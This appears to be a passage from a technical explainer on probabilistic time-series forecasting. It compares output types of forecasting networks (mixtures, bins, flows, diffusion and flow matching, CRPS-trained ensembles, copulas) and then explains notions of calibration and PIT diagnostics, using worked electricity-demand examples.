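DeepAR (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), developed at Amazon, is the best-known early network of this kind. At each step, a recurrent network takes in the previous value, known inputs such as the day of the week, and its own previous state, and outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next value. The distribution is Gaussian for continuous data and negative binomial, with mean μ and variance μ + αμ², for counts. To forecast further ahead, the program draws a value from the distribution, feeds it back as if it were an observation, and repeats. Each run gives one simulated path. Salinas and colleagues reported accuracy gains of around 15% over the best earlier methods.

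A distribution family designed for counts can still fit count data poorly. For the spare part that sells nothing on 80% of days and five units on the rest, the negative binomial with the highest likelihood has a mean of 1 and an α of about 10. It assigns a probability of 79% to zero sales, close to the true 80%, but 1.2% to sales of five units, which should be 20%. Its 90% quantile is three units instead of five.

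Mixtures relax the assumption. Toto 1.0 mixes Student-t distributions, while Salesforce's Moirai 1 mixes distributions from different families, including a log-normal for skewed data and a negative binomial for counts.

The extra freedom makes training less stable. If a component centres on a value that recurs exactly, such as the zeros of an idle server, each tenfold reduction in its standard deviation raises the density at that value tenfold and lowers the loss there by 2.3, without limit. The pinball loss cannot fall below zero, so it cannot be reduced indefinitely in this way. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto's mixture became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero, so they switched to quantiles.

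### Probabilities over bins

Some foundation models output bin probabilities, as Li and colleagues' histogram network does. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) puts Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS in this class. Chronos-T5, the forerunner of Chronos-2, rounds each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of tokens and predicts the next token, as a language model does. TabPFN-TS outputs a "bar distribution", which spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin. The cumulative distribution function is a step function for Chronos-T5 and piecewise linear for TabPFN-TS.

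The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the bin that contains the outcome. With bins of width w, the density in that bin is p/w, so the log-likelihood loss is −log p + log w. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the two losses train the network identically.

Bins handle gaps well. With edges at 49, 51 and 53 GW, the network can give each of the two middle bins 0.3% on the cold-front day, so that their total matches the true 0.6%. But cross-entropy does not depend on which bins are neighbours. If demand is 57 GW, a forecast that puts 90% on a bin next to the correct one has the same loss as a forecast that puts 90% on a bin 30 GW away, provided both give the correct bin the same probability. The network therefore has to learn from data that neighbouring bins represent similar demand.

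### Normalising flows

A normalising flow starts from a simple random variable and passes it through an invertible function whose parameters the network sets. If z is standard Gaussian with density φ and y = h(z), then the density of y is

f(y) = φ(z) / |h′(z)|, where z = h⁻¹(y).

Where h is steep, it spreads the same probability over a wider range of y, so the density is lower. Because the density has an exact formula, the network can train on the log-likelihood.

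For example, the function h(z) = 20.7 + 29.3 × exp(0.2485z) turns the Gaussian's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles into 42, 50 and 61 GW, the quantiles of the lopsided demand forecast. The slope is 7.3 at the median, so the density there is 0.399/7.3 = 0.055 per GW. The 99% quantile is 73 GW, between the 70 GW of the Gaussian tail and the 77 GW of the exponential one. In practice, a flow chains many such functions, which can bend the curve into almost any shape. The cold-front day is still hard to model, because h must be almost 300 times as steep in the gap as it is near the peaks.

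For several values at once, such as demand in ten regions, the slope becomes the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which generally takes a lot of computation. One common layer therefore leaves half the values unchanged and shifts and stretches the other half by amounts that depend on the first half. The determinant is then the product of the stretches. Zhang, Wen and colleagues, in *ProbTS*, tested GRU NVP, a recurrent forecaster with such layers. It belongs to a group of methods that did well on short horizons, but its performance dropped sharply on two long-horizon datasets, covering weather and electricity transformers.

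### Reusing past values

In *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*, Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023) argue that likelihoods, flows and quantile functions can all fail numerically, and that large production systems need a fallback that never fails. Their simplest method, NPTS, forecasts the next step by picking a past value at random, with recent values more likely. A seasonal version favours values from the same hour or weekday. In DeepNPTS, a network outputs the probability of picking each past value and trains on a sum of pinball losses, one for each distinct value in the window.

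This assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. For the spare part, the network only has to put 80% of the weight on days without sales and 20% on days with five. But the forecast cannot go outside the range of values in its window, so it cannot predict record demand. The tails are also coarse. If the network spreads its weight evenly over the past 21 noons, each carries 4.8%, and every quantile above about 95% equals the highest of them. Rangapuram and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for reliability.

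### Diffusion and flow matching

Some networks, such as diffusion models, give no density, only a way to draw samples. During training, the program takes a true future value, mixes it with a random amount of Gaussian noise, and gives the network the result together with the noise level and a summary of the history. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To forecast, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a plausible value remains.

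TimeGrad introduced this denoising approach to forecasting in 2021. It runs the whole denoising procedure for one time step, then feeds the result back in to generate the next. With 100 denoising steps, simulating 100 paths of 24 hourly steps requires 240,000 evaluations of the denoising network, although a computer can process the paths in parallel. Zhang and colleagues found that TimeGrad, too, lost accuracy at long horizons.

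Flow matching needs fewer steps. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, use it to generate a complete future in one piece, for all steps and all series. Let Y be the true future, Z random noise of the same shape, and t a number between 0 and 1. The training program places a point on the straight line between noise and data,

X = (1 − t)Z + tY,

and the network v learns to predict the direction of that line by minimising the average of

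‖v(X, t, history) − (Y − Z)‖².

To simulate a future, the program draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps.

Many lines from noise to data pass through the same point, so the network learns their average direction. Following this direction can still produce distinct futures instead of their average, as a simplified cold-front day shows. Suppose that demand will be either 44 or 58 GW with equal probability, and that the noise is Gaussian with a mean of 51 GW and a standard deviation of 7 GW. At t = 0 the noise contains no information about the outcome, so the best prediction points towards 51 GW. Later, a point above 51 GW is more likely to be on its way to 58 than to 44. With four equal steps, a path that starts at 54.5 GW moves to 53.6, 53.1, 54.0 and finally 58.0 GW. A path that starts at 47.5 GW ends at 44 GW.

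With a single step, however, every path would land on 51 GW, which is sure to be wrong, so flow models normally need tens of steps. Besher and colleagues describe Sundial, a foundation model trained with a flow-matching loss on continuous values, without converting them to tokens or assuming a parametric family of distributions. Yao and colleagues list 50 network evaluations per block of output for Sundial, and one or two for PathFM.

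PathFM needs so few evaluations because Yao and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first. They divided the path from noise to data into 20 intervals, and the second network predicts the directions for all 20 in one evaluation. During training, the first network supplies the correct direction at points the second one reaches. In their tests, one evaluation of the second network was slightly more accurate than ten steps of the first.

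A user can estimate the 90% quantile from 100 simulated values for noon by sorting them and taking roughly the 90th from the bottom. Even if the model is perfect, the number of values below the true 90% quantile varies around 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate usually falls between the true 87% and 93% quantiles.

### Ensembles trained on the CRPS

A network that outputs a set of simulated values, or ensemble, can also be trained directly against outcomes by minimizing the CRPS, which equals twice the average pinball loss. The CRPS can be computed from samples alone, as the average distance from the members to the outcome minus half the average distance between members. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps the members from collapsing onto one value.

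*DistPred* (Liang, Zhang and Yuan, 2024) trains a network on this score to output K values in one pass. Without independent noise, the best K values are quantiles at evenly spaced levels, which for K = 100 are 0.5%, 1.5%, ..., 99.5%. DistPred is therefore close to a quantile network with a very fine grid, though Liang and colleagues recommend a slightly different version of the score that uses less memory.

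When a network generates ensembles from random noise, training it on the ordinary CRPS favours ensembles that are too narrow. The ordinary formula averages the distance between members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, and these zero distances understate the spread. Suppose the two members are 47 and 55 GW and demand is 50 GW. Their average distance to the outcome is 4 GW. The average distance over all four pairs is also 4 GW, and subtracting half of it gives a score of 4 − 2 = 2. The "fair" CRPS counts only pairs of different members, which raises the average distance between members to 8 GW and gives a score of 4 − 4 = 0. If outcomes are Gaussian and the network draws eight independent members, the ordinary score is best when their standard deviation is only 79% of the true one. The fair score removes this bias at any ensemble size.

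In its final stage, PathFM trains on the fair CRPS with eight members. This is practical only because each member needs a single network evaluation, so training can compute how every weight affects the score. On fev-bench, the model's skill relative to repeating last season's values rose slightly, from 0.4471 to 0.4488, while a copy with the same amount of extra training but no CRPS stayed at 0.4471.

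Yao and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Jacq and colleagues applied the same idea to GenCast, a diffusion model that simulates global weather, refining it with an unbiased sample CRPS. Jacq and colleagues pass the training signal through one denoising step, whereas PathFM passes it through the whole route from noise to forecast.

The CRPS of each hour does not measure how values at different hours are related. Shuffling the members at one hour leaves every hourly score unchanged, even if it makes smooth paths jagged. PathFM therefore keeps training on the slower network's directions as well, because they preserve the shape of the paths. Yao and colleagues also tried adding a score for whole paths, but it made no measurable difference.

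### Whole paths and joint events

Once a model produces realistic paths, the user can answer questions about several time steps without further assumptions. The user can sum the seven days within each path to get the distribution of weekly demand, or estimate the chance that demand exceeds 65 GW at some point tomorrow as the fraction of paths in which it does.

A copula can produce paths from a network that outputs only a separate distribution for each time step. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian copula with one parameter ρ, the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history. If each day's forecast is Gaussian with a median of 1,200 GWh and a standard deviation of 50 GWh, and ρ = 0.8, the program might draw 1.28 from a standard Gaussian for Monday, which corresponds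 to the 90% level and so to 1,264 GWh. Tuesday's number is 0.8 × 1.28 plus 0.6 times a fresh draw. If that draw is −0.5, the result is 0.72, which corresponds to the 77% level and 1,236 GWh.

Baron and colleagues found these paths about as realistic as those made by feeding random draws back into the same models, and often more accurate. On daily M4 data, the copula method was 4 times as fast for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) applies copulas across several series as well as across time.

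Yao and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 tasks to test whether a learned path model does better. It scores complete paths, their totals, their maxima and when they first cross a threshold. The larger PathFM model, with 300 million weights, reached a skill of 0.546, and TimesFM-3 with Baron and colleagues' copula reached 0.545, a difference well within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues measured the value of learned dependence by keeping all of PathFM's simulated values at every step and changing only how they were joined into paths. The original paths had a skill of 0.552, compared with 0.532 for the one-parameter copula and 0.467 for independent pairing. So a simple copula recovers most of the benefit, at least on these tasks. It does worst when the history is short, presumably because ρ is then hard to estimate. With only 64 past values, PathFM had a skill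 of 0.434, compared with 0.403 for TimesFM-3 with the copula.

A model that forecasts by sampling can still produce poor paths. Toto 1.0 simulates its forecasts, yet it scored only 0.246, and its forecasts of maxima were worse than repeating last season's values. This is probably because it outputs a separate distribution for each of the 64 steps in a block, so the draws for different steps in a block are unrelated.

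### Three ways to extend a forecast

To forecast further ahead than a single pass covers, Timestral feeds back its medians, and t0-alpha feeds back its five quantiles. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods with a third, which feeds back random draws.

- TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt feed back the median or the mean, which takes one run per block.
- Moirai 2.0 feeds back nine quantiles, each in its own run, which Adler and colleagues call branching. The nine runs give 81 values per step, and the program reduces these to nine quantiles before the next round.
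- Toto 1.0 feeds back random draws, as DeepAR does. Adler and colleagues used 100 paths, and so 100 runs per block.

If the program feeds back the median, the forecast intervals can fail to widen as the horizon grows. Suppose that demand follows a random walk, changing each hour by an independent Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and that a model predicts the distribution one hour ahead perfectly. After h hours the true standard deviation is √h GW, because the variances of the changes add up. But the model treats each median it receives as the exact demand, so it forecasts every hour with a standard deviation of 1 GW.

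Branching on nine quantiles helps surprisingly little. The values from the 10% to the 90% quantile leave out both tails, so their variance is 0.6 instead of 1. The program therefore discards some of the uncertainty in every round, and the interval soon stops widening. The table gives the distance from the centre to each end of the 80% interval, and the share of outcomes the interval contains.

| What the program feeds back | 4 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
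|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.28 GW, 48% | 1.28 GW, 21% |
| Nine quantiles | 1.55 GW, 56% | 1.55 GW, 25% |
| Random draws (many paths) | 2.56 GW, 80% | 6.28 GW, 80% |

Real models forecast longer blocks, so the forecast becomes too narrow where one block meets the next. If the model forecasts the first 64 hours perfectly and the program then feeds the medians back as input for the next block, the forecast's standard deviation falls from 8 GW at hour 64 to 1 GW at hour 65. The 80% interval contains only 13% of outcomes at hour 65, and its coverage rises to 64% by hour 128.

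Drawing at random from nine quantiles, with no values beyond the outermost two, also makes the intervals too narrow. On the random walk, they are about 17% too narrow at long horizons and contain 71% of outcomes.

Adler and colleagues' results on real data, from forecasts 256 steps ahead with varying block lengths, fit this pattern. Both branching and random draws gave overconfident forecasts, more so with shorter blocks, but random draws were generally better calibrated. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, interval coverage was often at least 15 percentage points below the nominal level. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding forecasts back in as input, needed less computation and tended to be better calibrated.

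Feeding sampled values back into the network also lets errors accumulate, which Baron and colleagues call snowballing. In one of their examples, the simulated paths for a series with a steady linear trend suddenly grew exponentially. Salinas and colleagues had looked for such harm in DeepAR and found none, but they tested a model trained on closely related series. Zhang and colleagues found that models that feed back their forecasts perform worst on long horizons with strong trends and do better when the series is strongly seasonal.

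A median forecast can also stop fluctuating even when the system it describes never settles down. Yao and colleagues extended forecasts of chaotic systems to 4,096 steps. One was the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection that swings irregularly between two states. The forecast from a version of Chronos-2 that fed its point forecasts back in as inputs stopped swinging within 256 steps, while a path sampled from PathFM continued to swing.

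### Tails, cost and sampling error

The types of output differ in where their tails come from, and in how much work a path requires.

| Output | Upper tail | Network evaluations | Joint events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family or a mixture | Set by the family | One per block, or one per step and path with draws | Only with draws or a copula |
| Bins | Ends at the last bin | As above | As above |
| Normalising flow | Set by the starting distribution and the layers | One per step and path in GRU NVP | Yes |
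| Weighted past values | Ends at the highest past value | One per step and path | Yes |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Learned, but visible only through samples | Tens per path, or one or two after distillation | Yes |
| K values trained on the CRPS | Ends at the outermost value | One | Only with a copula |

Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that Amazon's Chronos models became faster and more accurate when they switched from simulated paths to quantiles. PathFM narrows the speed gap between the two approaches. Yao and colleagues found that, on one graphics processor, PathFM generated 32 paths of 288 steps in 52 milliseconds, while Chronos-2 took 22 milliseconds to produce nine quantiles and TimesFM-3 took 160. For 16 series at once, PathFM took 215 milliseconds, Chronos-2 took 67, and Sundial took more than a second.

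Simulation adds a sampling error that direct quantile outputs don't have. With m independent samples, the standard error of the τ-quantile is roughly √(τ(1 − τ)/m) divided by the density at that quantile. For the lopsided demand forecast, with the density from the flow example, 100 samples give a standard error of about 1.7 GW at the 90% quantile. Reducing it to 1 GW takes about 300 samples, and the same precision at the 99% quantile takes about 2,400. In 37% of ensembles of 100 samples, no sample exceeds the true 99% quantile.

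Small ensembles also make intervals too narrow on average. With 32 samples and the usual interpolation between sorted values, the estimated 10% quantile falls on average at the true 12.4% level, and the 90% quantile at 87.6%, so even a perfect model's 80% intervals would contain only about 75% of outcomes. When Yao and colleagues increased PathFM's ensemble from 32 to 1,024 samples, the coverage of its 80% intervals rose by a similar amount, 4 percentage points.

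Yao and colleagues avoid part of this error by spreading the starting noise evenly instead of drawing it independently. At each step, the 32 paths use one value from each of 32 equally likely ranges. These 32 paths were almost as accurate on fev-bench as 256 independent ones. The fev-bench score uses only quantiles from 10% to 90%, however, so it gives little indication of how well 32 paths represent rare events.

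When an event's probability p is estimated from m independent simulated paths, the standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(mp)). If demand has a 1% chance of exceeding the grid's capacity at some hour tomorrow, the standard error with 100 paths is about as large as the probability. Reducing it to a tenth of the probability takes 9,900 paths. A parametric density for a single hour gives the probability of exceeding capacity in that hour without sampling error, but the answer depends on the tail of the chosen family.

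## Calibration and its weaker and stronger forms

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes look like random draws from its predictive distributions. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, define more than a dozen versions of calibration, and a forecaster can satisfy some of them and still mislead its users.

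Interval coverage is the easiest form of calibration to check. But 80% intervals can have the right coverage even if every miss is an outcome above the upper end. An operator who treats the upper end as the 90% quantile would then run short twice as often as planned. A fuller check has to test all quantiles together.

### PIT values

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome, F(y), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below that outcome. With the demand forecast of 42, 50 and 61 GW, an outcome of 50 GW has a PIT value of 0.5 and an outcome of 61 GW has one of 0.9. Linear interpolation between the quantiles gives a PIT value of about 0.75 for an outcome of 57 GW.

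Suppose that F is continuous and strictly increasing, and that it is the true distribution of the outcome Y. For any p between 0 and 1, F(Y) is at most p exactly when Y is at most the p-quantile. So

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

which means that the PIT value is uniform between 0 and 1. The shape of F drops out of the calculation. An analyst can therefore put the PIT value of a skewed forecast for Tuesday in the same histogram as that of a two-peaked forecast for Wednesday. Without this pooling there would be nothing to test, because each forecast has only one outcome.

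A forecaster is probabilistically calibrated if its PIT values are uniform. An outcome falls at or below the predicted 90% quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most 0.9, so probabilistic calibration means that every predicted quantile has the right coverage on average. Dawid suggested checking forecasts this way in 1984, and *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) made the check popular.

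### Reading the histograms

The usual display is a histogram of the PIT values. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, consider 10 or 20 bins adequate. With 90 noon forecasts and ten bins, each bin should contain about nine values if the forecaster is calibrated.

The shape suggests what is wrong. Suppose noon demand is Gaussian with a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 6 GW. The table shows where the PIT values fall for a correct forecast and three faulty ones.

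| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation of 3 GW | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation of 12 GW | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Humped |
| Mean of 47 GW | 4% | 18% | 22% | Slopes upwards |

If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails. If they are too wide, too many land near the middle. The histogram slopes upward when the forecasts are too low and downward when they are too high.

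These readings are not certain, as Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). A U shape can also come from a bias that changes with conditions. Suppose the forecasts have the correct standard deviation, 6 GW, but their mean is 6 GW too high on mild days and 6 GW too low on cold ones, with equal numbers of each. Each outer bin then holds 20% of the PIT values, and the middle fifth of the range holds 12%. An analyst who concluded that the forecasts were too narrow might widen them to a standard deviation of 8.5 GW, which would make the histogram much flatter without removing either bias.

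For an ensemble of simulated values, meteorologists use the rank histogram, which three groups proposed independently in 1996 and 1997. The outcome's rank is the number of ensemble members below it, so n members give n + 1 possible ranks. If the outcome and the members are independent draws from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, and each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). With 32 members, demand should exceed all of them on about one day in 33. The histogram's shape is interpreted in the same way as before.

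A flat rank histogram is evidence that the ensemble members are random draws from the right distribution. But intervals taken directly from a small ensemble's sample quantiles are too narrow even when the model is perfect, so a flat histogram doesn't justify using those quantiles without adjustment. Resin and colleagues show in general that a random sample, used as if it were the whole predictive distribution, is not probabilistically calibrated for continuous outcomes.

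### Four imaginary forecasters

A flat PIT histogram is also weaker evidence than it looks, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a simulation. Each of its 10,000 steps draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). In weather forecasting, μ would be the current state of the atmosphere, which contains everything a forecaster could know. The table shows what four competing forecasters issue and how often their intervals contained the outcome.

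| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 51.2% | 90.0% |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) every time | 51.3% | 90.7% |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where a coin toss sets τ to 1 or −1 | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), chosen at random | 50.9% | 89.5% |

All four PIT histograms look flat. The unfocused forecaster's 50% intervals even had coverage closest to 50%, because the ideal forecaster's coverage was off by 1.2 percentage points by chance.

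The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts N(0, 2). Over many steps, the outcomes follow this distribution, since the variance of μ and the variance around μ add up to 2. The forecast is therefore the true distribution of an outcome when μ is unknown, and the PIT values are exactly uniform.

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. Let Φ be the distribution function of N(0, 1). When τ = 1, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below μ + x is

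A(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)].

When τ = −1, the predicted probability of an outcome below μ + x is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)], which equals A(x + 1). If A(a) = p, the predicted p-quantile is therefore μ + a when τ = 1 and μ + a − 1 when τ = −1. Outcomes fall below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(a) and Φ(a − 1), which average to A(a) = p. At the median, the two probabilities are 69% and 31%.

Hamill's forecaster takes each forecast from one of three biased forecasters. Their 90% quantiles have coverage of 96%, 78% and 95%, which averages 89.9%. At every level, the average coverage is within 0.32 percentage points of the nominal level. Hamill's forecaster therefore fails probabilistic calibration, but by too little to show up in a histogram of 10,000 values.

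Splitting the data reveals the flaws, but each forecaster needs a different split. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, sorted the outcomes into four groups by the value of μ and drew a PIT histogram for each group. The climatological forecaster's histograms were clearly not flat. In the quarter of cases with the highest μ, seven outcomes in eight exceed this forecaster's median of 0. The unfocused forecaster's histograms stayed flat in all four groups because the cancellation holds at every value of μ.

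To expose the unfocused forecaster, the analyst has to sort by the forecasts. The predicted median is μ + ½ or μ − ½, so the coin toss is more likely to have raised an unusually high median than lowered it. When the predicted median is 2, the outcome falls below it 65% of the time, and when it is −2, only 35% of the time. Hamill's forecaster is easiest to expose by sorting by interval width. The wide 80% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, and the narrow ones contain 75%.

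### From weak to strong

Forms of calibration differ mainly in how finely they divide forecasts into groups within which coverage must be right. If coverage is right within every small group, it is also right in any larger group made up of them. But coverage can be right in a large group and wrong in the small groups within it, because their errors can cancel. Each standard in the table implies those above it, and the last column gives an example of a forecaster who meets that standard but not the next.

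| Notion | Requirement | Passes here, fails the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Interval coverage | The 80% interval contains 80% of outcomes | A forecaster whose misses are all on the high side |
| Probabilistic calibration | Every quantile has the right coverage on average | The unfocused forecaster |
| Calibration given the predicted quantile | Every quantile has the right coverage among occasions with the same predicted value for that quantile | The two-range forecaster described below |
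| Auto-calibration | Among occasions with the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution | The climatological forecaster |
| Conditional coverage | Every quantile has the right coverage for each state of the inputs | A forecaster who lacks a relevant input |
| Ideal forecast | The forecast is the true distribution given everything there is to know | |

Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, construct several forecasters to distinguish the middle rows of the table. One of them, restated here in terms of demand in gigawatts, always assigns half its probability to a low range and half to a high range, spread evenly within each. The example has four equally common kinds of day.

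| Forecast low range | Forecast high range | True probability of the low range |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45 GW | 50–55 GW | 75% |
| 40–45 GW | 55–60 GW | 25% |
| 45–50 GW | 50–55 GW | 25% |
| 45–50 GW | 55–60 GW | 75% |

The forecast gives the low range a 50% probability every day, which is wrong every day. But the errors cancel at every quantile. For example, the predicted 10% quantile is always either 41 or 46 GW. It is 41 GW on the first two kinds of day, when demand falls below it with probabilities of 15% and 5%, or 10% on average. The errors also cancel on the days when it is 46 GW. An analyst has to look at both ends of the forecast together to find the problem.

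Auto-calibration requires that, across the occasions on which a forecaster issues the same distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Resin and colleagues call this very difficult, if not impossible, to check when outcomes are real numbers, because a forecaster who issues a new distribution every day may never issue the same one twice, which leaves no groups to compare. The difficulty disappears for yes-or-no events, such as whether demand will exceed 65 GW, because the forecast is a single probability and an analyst can collect the days on which it was near 20%. Probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for such events, but not for events with three or more possible outcomes.

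Strähl and Ziegel are more optimistic and develop tests that include auto-calibration as a special case. They also show that fine groupings can need a lot of data. They simulated an older test for yes-or-no events, sorting the forecasts of two competitors into 25 combinations. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 outcomes, but in 85% of runs with a million.

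Grouping occasions by predicted variance can also mislead. Gneiting and Resin point out that an auto-calibrated forecast can fail a check that compares the predicted variance with the variance of the outcomes in each group. For example, the ideal forecaster always predicts a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of 2 because their means differ from one occasion to the next. Quantiles, means and probabilities of exceeding a threshold do not have this problem.

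Auto-calibration is the strongest notion that involves only forecasts and outcomes. Conditional coverage, which also involves the inputs, is stronger only if it holds at every quantile level and the forecast depends only on those inputs. For example, an 80% interval with the right coverage at every temperature could still have all its misses on one side. The unfocused forecaster's quantiles have the right coverage for every value of μ, but its forecasts also depend on a coin toss. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove that a forecast is the true distribution given some information if and only if it is a function of that information and its PIT value is uniform and independent of that information.

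So a forecaster with full conditional coverage has made perfect use of the inputs it has, but other useful inputs may exist. Suppose μ is the sum of two independent parts, a and b, each with a variance of ½, and the forecaster sees only a. The best forecast is N(a, 1.5), which has correct coverage for every value of a. But when b is one standard deviation above its mean, 76% of outcomes exceed the predicted median. Similarly, a demand forecaster may know the temperature but not the date of a televised cup final. Many statisticians therefore call a forecast "ideal" only relative to stated information. By that definition, the climatological forecaster is also ideal relative to no information.

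Two other notions of calibration use fixed thresholds instead of quantiles. Marginal calibration requires the average of the predictive distributions to match the overall distribution of outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues show that it neither implies probabilistic calibration nor follows from it. The unfocused forecaster is not marginally calibrated, because the average forecast is too spread out. A forecaster who gets the sign wrong and issues N(−μ, 1) is marginally calibrated, although the 80% intervals contain only 43% of outcomes. Threshold calibration is stricter. On days when the forecast gives demand a 10% chance of exceeding 65 GW, it should do so one time in ten. This may be the most useful notion for an operator with a fixed capacity.

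### Independence from one forecast to the next

Diebold and colleagues showed that the PIT values of one-step-ahead forecasts are independent as well as uniform if each forecast is the true distribution given everything that has happened so far. Tomorrow's PIT value is then uniform whatever happened up to today, so the past, including earlier PIT values, does not help predict it. Strähl and Ziegel extend the result to forecasters who also use other sources, such as a weather model.

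This gives analysts a second check, which can catch forecasters whose histograms are flat. If μ has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days, the climatological forecaster still has uniform PIT values, but high values tend to follow high ones, with a correlation of about 0.43. Each forecast is auto-calibrated on its own, so auto-calibration of the individual forecasts does not guarantee that the PIT values are independent. This check would not have helped in the original simulation, because μ was drawn anew at every step and all four forecasters had independent PIT values.

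At longer horizons, even ideal forecasts have dependent PIT values. Suppose demand follows a random walk, and each day a forecaster predicts demand two days ahead. Monday's forecast for Wednesday misses the changes on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday's forecast for Thursday misses those on Wednesday and Thursday. If demand jumps on Wednesday, both forecasts are too low. The two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing the forecaster knew could have reduced it. For hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead, neighbouring errors share 23 of their 24 changes, and the correlation is 0.96.

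The PIT values of ideal forecasts k steps ahead can depend on each other when they are fewer than k steps apart. Those k or more steps apart are independent, so an analyst can test every k-th value, but this discards most of the data. The 24 PIT values within one day's hourly forecast are also dependent, because a surprise in the first hour often persists into later hours.

Successive forecasts of a single outcome should meet a further standard. Wilkinson and Ferro call them auto-calibrated if each is the outcome's true distribution given that forecast and all earlier ones. They prove that auto-calibrated forecasts must form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next forecast is the current one. Suppose Monday's forecast gives demand a 10% chance of exceeding 61 GW on Thursday, and Tuesday's will either lower that to 4% or raise it to 28%. The drop must then be three times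 as likely as the rise, so that the average is still 10%.

The standard rules out forecasts that swing back and forth predictably, as well as some smoothing. A forecaster who averages each new forecast with the previous published one, as in the simple method that worked nearly as well as StableSQF, holds back part of the new information until the next update. If the underlying forecasts are a martingale, anyone who sees them can predict which way the published forecast will move next.

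### Errors that cancel across a forecast window

Researchers usually summarise a PIT histogram in one number. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the average absolute gap between nominal and observed coverage over a set of quantile levels. If 14%, 52% and 85% of outcomes fall at or below the predicted 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the gaps are 4, 2 and 5 percentage points, so the PCE is 0.037.

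*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* distinguishes three ways to combine the many future steps in a forecast window. Let q(h, τ) be the predicted τ-quantile at horizon h. Let r(h, τ) = P(Y_h ≤ q(h, τ)) − τ be its coverage error, which is positive when coverage is too high. Let C(h, τ) = P(Y_h ≤ q(h, τ) | q(h, τ)) be the coverage given the value of the predicted quantile.

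- The pooled error, PCE_pool, is the average over levels of |average over horizons of r(h, τ)|.
- The horizon-wise error, PCE_avg, is the average over levels and horizons of |r(h, τ)|.
- The quantile-conditioned error, QCE_avg, is the average over levels and horizons of E|C(h, τ) − τ|.

Each is at most as large as the next. For the first pair, the triangle inequality states that the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. At every level, therefore,

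|average over h of r(h, τ)| ≤ average over h of |r(h, τ)|,

and averaging over levels gives PCE_pool ≤ PCE_avg.

For the second pair, the average of C(h, τ) over all predicted values is the ordinary coverage at that horizon, so r(h, τ) = E[C(h, τ)] − τ. The absolute value is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality gives

|r(h, τ)| = |E[C(h, τ) − τ]| ≤ E|C(h, τ) − τ|.

Averaging over levels and horizons gives PCE_avg ≤ QCE_avg. The average over horizons cannot exceed QCE_max, the value at the worst horizon, so PCE_avg ≤ QCE_avg ≤ QCE_max.

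Suppose a model forecasts demand one hour and 24 hours ahead, and an analyst checks only the 90% quantile. At each horizon, this quantile is low in half of the forecasts and high in the other half.

| Share of outcomes at or below the predicted 90% quantile | 1 hour ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecasts | 98% | 72% |
| High forecasts | 98% | 92% |
| All forecasts | 98% | 82% |

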